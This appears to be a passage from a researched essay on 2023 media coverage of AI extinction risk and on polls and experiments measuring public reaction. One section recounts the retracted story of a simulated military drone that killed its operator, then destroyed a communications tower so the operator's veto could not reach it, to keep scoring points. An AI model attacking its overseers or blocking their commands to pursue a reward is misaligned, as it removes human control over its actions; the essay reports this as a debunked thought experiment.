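This is a mechanism, which the statement had lacked, and it needs no evil robot or sudden awakening. It describes a loss of control, which is a form of existential risk but doesn't by itself mean extinction. For everyone to die, the AI systems in charge would also have to behave in ways that people can't survive. Hendrycks writes that the future would depend on "the nature of these AI agents", which leaves room for bad and less bad outcomes.

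*The AI détente*, by the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2023), starts even further from the cover's subject. Its first three sentences are about medical breakthroughs, prosperity and powerful new tools for generations not yet born. It then turns to what Bremmer calls the biggest risks, beginning with bots that make it harder to tell fact from fiction and with state surveillance in China and its client states. These harms are immediate or nearly so. Readers who bought the magazine to learn how real the risk of extinction was would have found that Bremmer addressed a different question.

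The TIME cover and the articles inside served different purposes, as at most magazines. But far more people see a cover than read the articles, particularly once its image circulates online. The only hint of doubt on the cover was the question mark in the smaller line of text.

TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* reported an angry reception, based on a handful of Twitter replies from people it did not name. One wrote "Tech doomers at it again". Another said TIME would struggle to claim it fought fake news after a cover that was "not only widely inaccurate but dangerous". A third brought up TIME's old cover about the Y2K computer bug, and others posted jokes, some involving Elmo from Sesame Street. TheWrap quoted no scientist, media critic or rival editor, and TIME did not answer its request for comment.

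A few hostile replies show that some people disliked the cover, but not how readers in general took it. Any magazine with a circulation of about 1.35 million, TheWrap's figure for TIME in 2022, will attract some hostile replies. TheWrap's headline also exaggerates, which is the fault it reports in the cover. It describes TIME as "declaring" the end of humanity, although the cover asked how real the risk was, as TheWrap's article acknowledges. The headline's phrase "Slammed as Fake News" is based on one person's tweet.

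### The drone that did not kill its operator

Two stories in early June went further from the facts than any of the front pages. One began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone whose task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missiles, so every "no" denied it points, and it killed the operator. When its trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it attacked the communication tower instead, to stop the "no" from getting through.

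The society published a summary of the conference that referred to "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". The programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied the relevant passage to his blog on 1 June. Vice's *AI controlled drone goes rogue kills human operator in USAF simulated test* brought the story to a much larger audience that day.

Vice logged three revisions to its article. At 8.37 pm on 1 June its editors put quotation marks around "kills" in the headline and made it clearer that no actual person had died. At 12.55 am they revised the headline and article again because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. They made the third revision at 7.30 am, after the society passed on a statement from Hamilton, who said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

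The headline writer was only partly to blame. "Simulated test" came from the conference organisers, and Hamilton's quoted words could hardly mean anything else. An Air Force spokesperson said that his comments "were taken out of context", but his own admission that he misspoke fits the quotation better. Vice's mistake was to publish before Hamilton's test wing had replied to its request for comment, when the claim needed more checking than most. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), the BBC found a number of defence and AI experts who had been "very sceptical" of the first reports.

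By then the story had spread. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found several versions on Facebook and a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that described it as a real Air Force project. Other outlets had also picked it up, including the car website Jalopnik, which followed with *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners might have run, but it concluded that there was no evidence of the incident once the person who described it had taken it back.

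The timing probably helped. Hundreds of experts had warned of extinction two days earlier without explaining how it might come about, and this story described a machine that turned on its human operator for reasons anybody could follow. Vice compared the drone with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which removes whoever gets in its way. Hamilton continued to call the drone's behaviour "a plausible outcome", and said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that. After the correction, readers no longer had any reason to think the event had happened, but the story was as good an illustration as before of how a badly chosen goal can go wrong.

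### Matt Clifford and the two-year deadline

On Monday 5 June, TalkTV interviewed Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on a new government taskforce for AI. *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), a PA report in The Irish Times, quotes him at length. Clifford said AI could already help people design biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and that the models he expected in two years could make such threats deadly enough to "kill many humans – not all humans". He conceded that the idea that computers might surpass human intelligence within two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum". When the presenter asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered, "I think it is not zero."

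He mentioned two years when discussing weapons that might kill many people and a machine intelligence forecast that he considered aggressive, but he gave no date for human extinction.

Later reports departed from Clifford's words to varying degrees. The Irish Times's headline about AI helping to produce "killer weapons within two years" was close to what he said. The headline of The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* used his words but ended the quotation just before "not all humans", though the article gives it in full. The Week made the interview the top item in its digest of 6 June, under the heading "AI human threat by 2025", and its first sentence changed Clifford's "could" to "will be powerful enough". Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser* went furthest, opening with the claim that society "may have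 just two years to save the world". It also made an error in the other direction, dropping a "not" and reporting that Clifford put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at "zero".

IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk* reported that Clifford said the headlines did not reflect his views. On Twitter he wrote that the short and long-term risks were real and deserved urgent thought, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". His correction was milder than Hamilton's because he had less to take back. He had said both "kill many humans" and "two years", and an adviser to the prime minister who uses those phrases on television can expect to see them in a headline. His complaint is strongest against the headlines that turned a warning about weapons into a countdown to the end of the world. The Irish Times headline is decent evidence that an accurate version would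 have fitted in the space.

The coverage reached ministers within a day. Paul Scully, the technology minister, told an industry conference on the Tuesday that people who talked only about a "rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good AI was already doing, such as mapping proteins for medical research. He said a dystopian and a utopian future were both possible. The Independent opened its article with his warning that AI could create a "dystopia" and mentioned the utopian possibility only later.

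### An editor's view

None of the editors behind these headlines explained their choices at the time, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), published on 7 June, gives the views of John Mecklin, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin in 1945. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, a yearly judgement of how close humanity is to destroying itself, which then stood at 90 seconds to midnight.

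Mecklin had told a climate journalism project the year before that the Bulletin covers "the most important things first and most strongly". He argued that if journalists don't pay attention to existential issues first, "there won't be a civilization" left for the other issues to play out in. Taken alone, that argument would justify frequent front pages about extinction. Jon Allsop, who introduced the interview, thought journalists might all have to get used to covering AI that way, because experts were at least debating whether it posed an existential threat.

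The Bulletin's own report on the statement, Goudarzi (2023), was modest by comparison. Mecklin called it "a short piece", and it noted that the statement existed and that people had differing "takes" on AI's present and future dangers. Mike Laws, who interviewed Mecklin, suggested that Goudarzi had sounded sceptical, and asked whether it was odd for a magazine founded by bomb-makers to criticise AI developers for raising the alarm about their own work. Mecklin saw no contradiction, since the Bulletin had always published conflicting views. He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's possible harms seriously and start designing rules for it.

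His principle is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons, because everybody agrees that nuclear weapons exist and what they do. With AI, an editor who wants to put the most important things first has to decide how likely the danger is, and Mecklin said that scientists and policy experts differed significantly over whether and when machine superintelligence would arrive. The board of experts that sets the Doomsday Clock had discussed those differences too. In 2020, Mecklin had described the Bulletin's coverage as about 40% nuclear and 40% climate, with the rest covering AI and other disruptive technologies, mostly as things that could make the two main threats worse.

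Laws did not ask Mecklin about headlines. But to show the range of opinion at the Bulletin, Mecklin recommended an article that its chief executive had co-written for Newsweek in May. Newsweek's headline, "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", was at least as blunt as anything on the British front pages of 31 May.

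## What the public took from the coverage

After spring 2023, more people named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, and more were uneasy about AI in general. Pollsters found much less evidence that people had come to expect extinction.

### Repeated polls

Since 2016 the polling company YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three causes most likely to make humanity extinct. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in June 2023 (YouGov, 2023). AI was the only cause whose share rose in those last 15 months, though it remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

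Over the same period, the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at 9–11%. The two results are compatible because people can add AI to a list of dangers without thinking extinction is any closer. The change looks more like agenda-setting than new alarm. Support among Britons for government contingency plans against threats from AI did rise 20 points in a year to 64%, roughly level with support for plans against meteorites. But only 17% said their first thoughts about AI were of an apocalypse, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

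The first poll in the American series, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth." YouGov asked a smaller sample the same question that November. YouGov (2025) reported two more results, and YouGov (2026) provides the most recent figure in the table.

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
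|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | not given | not given | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The later polls have margins of error of up to four points, so the first and last results are statistically indistinguishable. The dip between them is probably real, since MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a late 2024 survey question about the same possibility. So if the spring 2023 coverage did raise concern, some of that increase had faded within two years, and something later raised concern again.

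Overall concern can also hold steady while concern within groups changes. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Partisan news habits don't obviously explain this, because right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks slightly more often in the 2022–24 sample of AI news.

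Critics of the first American poll suspected that its earlier questions, one of which quoted the pause letter's warning, had primed people. YouGov therefore ran a second poll on 7–11 April 2023. It moved the pause question later, asked first about extinction from any cause, and listed AI among nine possible causes. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 10% did. The total for AI was again 46%. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%).

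In the second poll, only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. This is inconsistent, because the general danger includes the particular one. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction would be dreadful but is very unlikely could reasonably answer either "very concerned" or "not very concerned". For both reasons, changes in concern over time are more informative than its level.

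Polls with other wordings have found very different levels of concern. In March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." It is much easier to agree that something could threaten survival than that it will end the human race. The Quinnipiac poll also followed a wave of warnings about rogue AI agents, so wording may not account for the whole difference. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

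The largest shift around 2023 was in answers to a Pew Research Center question about the increased use of AI in daily life, which didn't mention extinction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has barely changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026.

General wariness of AI and fear of extinction seem to be largely separate attitudes, so the jump in Pew's survey is poor evidence of a public reaction to the extinction story. In 2023, Pew found that 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42% of those under 30. The order was reversed in YouGov's second poll, where 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with only 30% of those aged 65 and over.

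### Why the polls cannot isolate the coverage

ChatGPT reached the public at the same time as the extinction story. Between 2022 and mid-2023, millions of people tried a chatbot, heard colleagues talk about one, or worried about what it would do to their work. Any of these experiences could have changed poll results even without headlines about extinction. People who used AI tools at least somewhat often were more concerned about AI ending humanity (63%) than people who never used them (37%). But younger people both use AI more and worry more, so this difference doesn't show that use causes worry.

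The timing of the polls also makes it hard to measure the coverage's effect on opinion. The British readings are 15 months apart and span every relevant event, including ChatGPT's launch. The American series starts on 3 April 2023, after the pause letter and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME, so it has no baseline from before the story began.

The closest thing to a before-and-after measure of public opinion is a pair of polls of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023). It surveyed 2,444 people on 14 April and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement and the front pages of 31 May all came between the two polls.

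Both polls included a question about how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. The share answering "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share answering "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. The researchers calculated that a randomly chosen person in June would be more worried than a randomly chosen person in April 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Seven weeks of intense coverage had therefore made little or no difference to everyday worry about AI. The question did not cover worry about extinction, which could have risen more.

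Respondents to the June poll also read the extinction statement itself. An estimated 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. But agreeing didn't commit respondents to anything, and Rethink Priorities warned that those who agreed might not support particular policies.

Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was around 1%. In April, an estimated 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely", but those questions covered the next 10 and 50 years and offered verbal options. Part of the difference must come from the longer period, and part probably comes from the format, since many people have no settled probability in mind and produce one only when asked for a percentage.

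### An experiment with real news items

An experiment can avoid the problem of timing because the researcher decides who sees what. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory (2023), an organisation that works to raise awareness of such risks, showed seven real media items to 350 US residents, 50 for each item. The items came from The Economist, CNBC, CNN, TIME (two articles, one of them Yudkowsky's) and Fox News (an article and a video).

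Participants answered the same questions before and after seeing a news item. They ranked three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the likelihood of extinction, and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10. All three measures rose for every item. About half of those who saw Yudkowsky's article or the items from The Economist, CNBC or CNN gave AI more prominence in their ranking, compared with around 30% for the two Fox News items. Yudkowsky's article raised the average likelihood estimate most, by 11 points. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points.

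The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, against 55–62% for Fox News. This is plausible, but the outlets' items also differed in content, length and speaker, any of which could explain the gap. The groups were also small, so the difference between The Economist's 52% and CNN's 48% is only two people.

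A more basic weakness is the lack of a control group. People who answer a question about extinction, read an article about AI causing it, and then see the same question again can guess what the researchers are interested in. Some of the increase would probably have appeared whatever the article's merits. The Observatory acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects, relied on self-reports and sampled only English speakers in the US. Its aims give it a reason to hope for positive results, although a TIME piece co-written by its director, Otto Barten, and the Fox News article were the weakest items on the likelihood measure.

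The answers people gave before seeing anything may be more useful. The share of participants who mentioned AI among the three events rose from 6.9% in the December 2022 round to 12.3% in April 2023. That is an increase of 78%, not the 178% the Observatory reported. It resembles YouGov's British result and is ambiguous in the same way, because at least 80% of each April group had heard of ChatGPT.

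### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics of the coverage worried less that people would believe in extinction risk than that attention to it would reduce concern about immediate harms, an idea called the distraction hypothesis. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* presented a prominent version of it.

The editorial made two main objections to "doomsday talk". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build and control it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editors compared the talk to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues.

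The philosopher Huw Price replied first with a co-author, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), and later alone, in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). In the latter, he asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since sensible regulation has to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later choices. He accepted that time and money are finite, but thought this favoured working on the risks together.

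Price's larger complaint was about standards of evidence. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage the shuttle's seals, and it broke up, killing all seven crew members. By this principle, people who want to set aside extinction risk from AI carry the heavier burden of proof and have to be extremely sure. Price did not think Nature's editors could be that sure.

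One objection is that such a rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough catastrophe. Price answered that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". That answer depends on the estimates, which researchers dispute.

Price and Nature were partly arguing about different things. Price defended taking the risk seriously, whereas the distraction hypothesis is that doing so draws attention away from other concerns. Knowing whether the danger is real would not settle whether warnings about it crowd out discussion of biased software, and that has to be measured. Price treated the suggestion that companies gain from the talk mainly as an attack on scientists' motives, but his principle doesn't show that it is false.

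In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second saw five about its immediate harms, and a third saw five about its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

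The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. On a ten-point scale in Study 3 it was 0.31, which was not statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. These effects are modest, and proportionally much smaller than most of those the Observatory found. People in the Observatory's test read or watched whole items, which may persuade more than headlines do, but the test's lack of a control group probably also explains part of the difference.

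In Study 1, the same headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts that they would lower concern about those harms. In Study 3, the rise was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Participants generally rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

In one contrary result, from Study 2, people who had seen the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a bigger change than most of the others. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the studies, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After correction for multiple tests, the result had a p-value of 0.051, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

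The main reason to doubt the Study 2 result is that it did not recur in Study 3; missing a cutoff by a thousandth is not enough to dismiss it. Study 3 had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one picked at random, and it found a small, unreliable rise in the same measure. That measure was how much the harms would matter if they happened. When asked how likely the harms were to happen, the same Study 2 group leaned, if anything, towards thinking them more likely. Distraction remains possible on that one measure, but the results show no consistent pattern.

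The experiments differed from spring 2023 in important ways. They took place between February and June 2024, when most participants had presumably already heard of the idea of AI extinction and so had less room to react. Participants read rewritten headlines in one sitting, whereas newspaper readers in 2023 saw the story for weeks, accompanied by pictures of Turing Award winners and a TIME cover. Participants could also rate every risk highly, while an editor filling a front page or a minister with one afternoon for AI has to prioritize.

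Google searches are weaker evidence of where public attention went. People searched more for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright after the spring's burst of interest in existential risk than before it. In a simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 to late 2023, more interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were close to zero. The model assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing driving both sorts of search, which is almost certainly false.

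The experiments and searches cannot settle how the coverage affected legislators and funders, whose attention was the critics' main concern. Events in late 2023 point in both directions, and nobody knows whether they would have gone differently without the coverage. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, but three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI summit in November dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

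### Belief without priority

People can also believe in a danger but give it little weight when they vote. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

The headline is unfair to these voters, who may care a good deal about AI even if they rank the cost of living and health care above it. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. He and his colleagues expected opinion to shift quickly if that happened.

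Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two priorities. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did. Another 4% or so put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, so most of the few voters who made AI a priority seem to have had some other reason.
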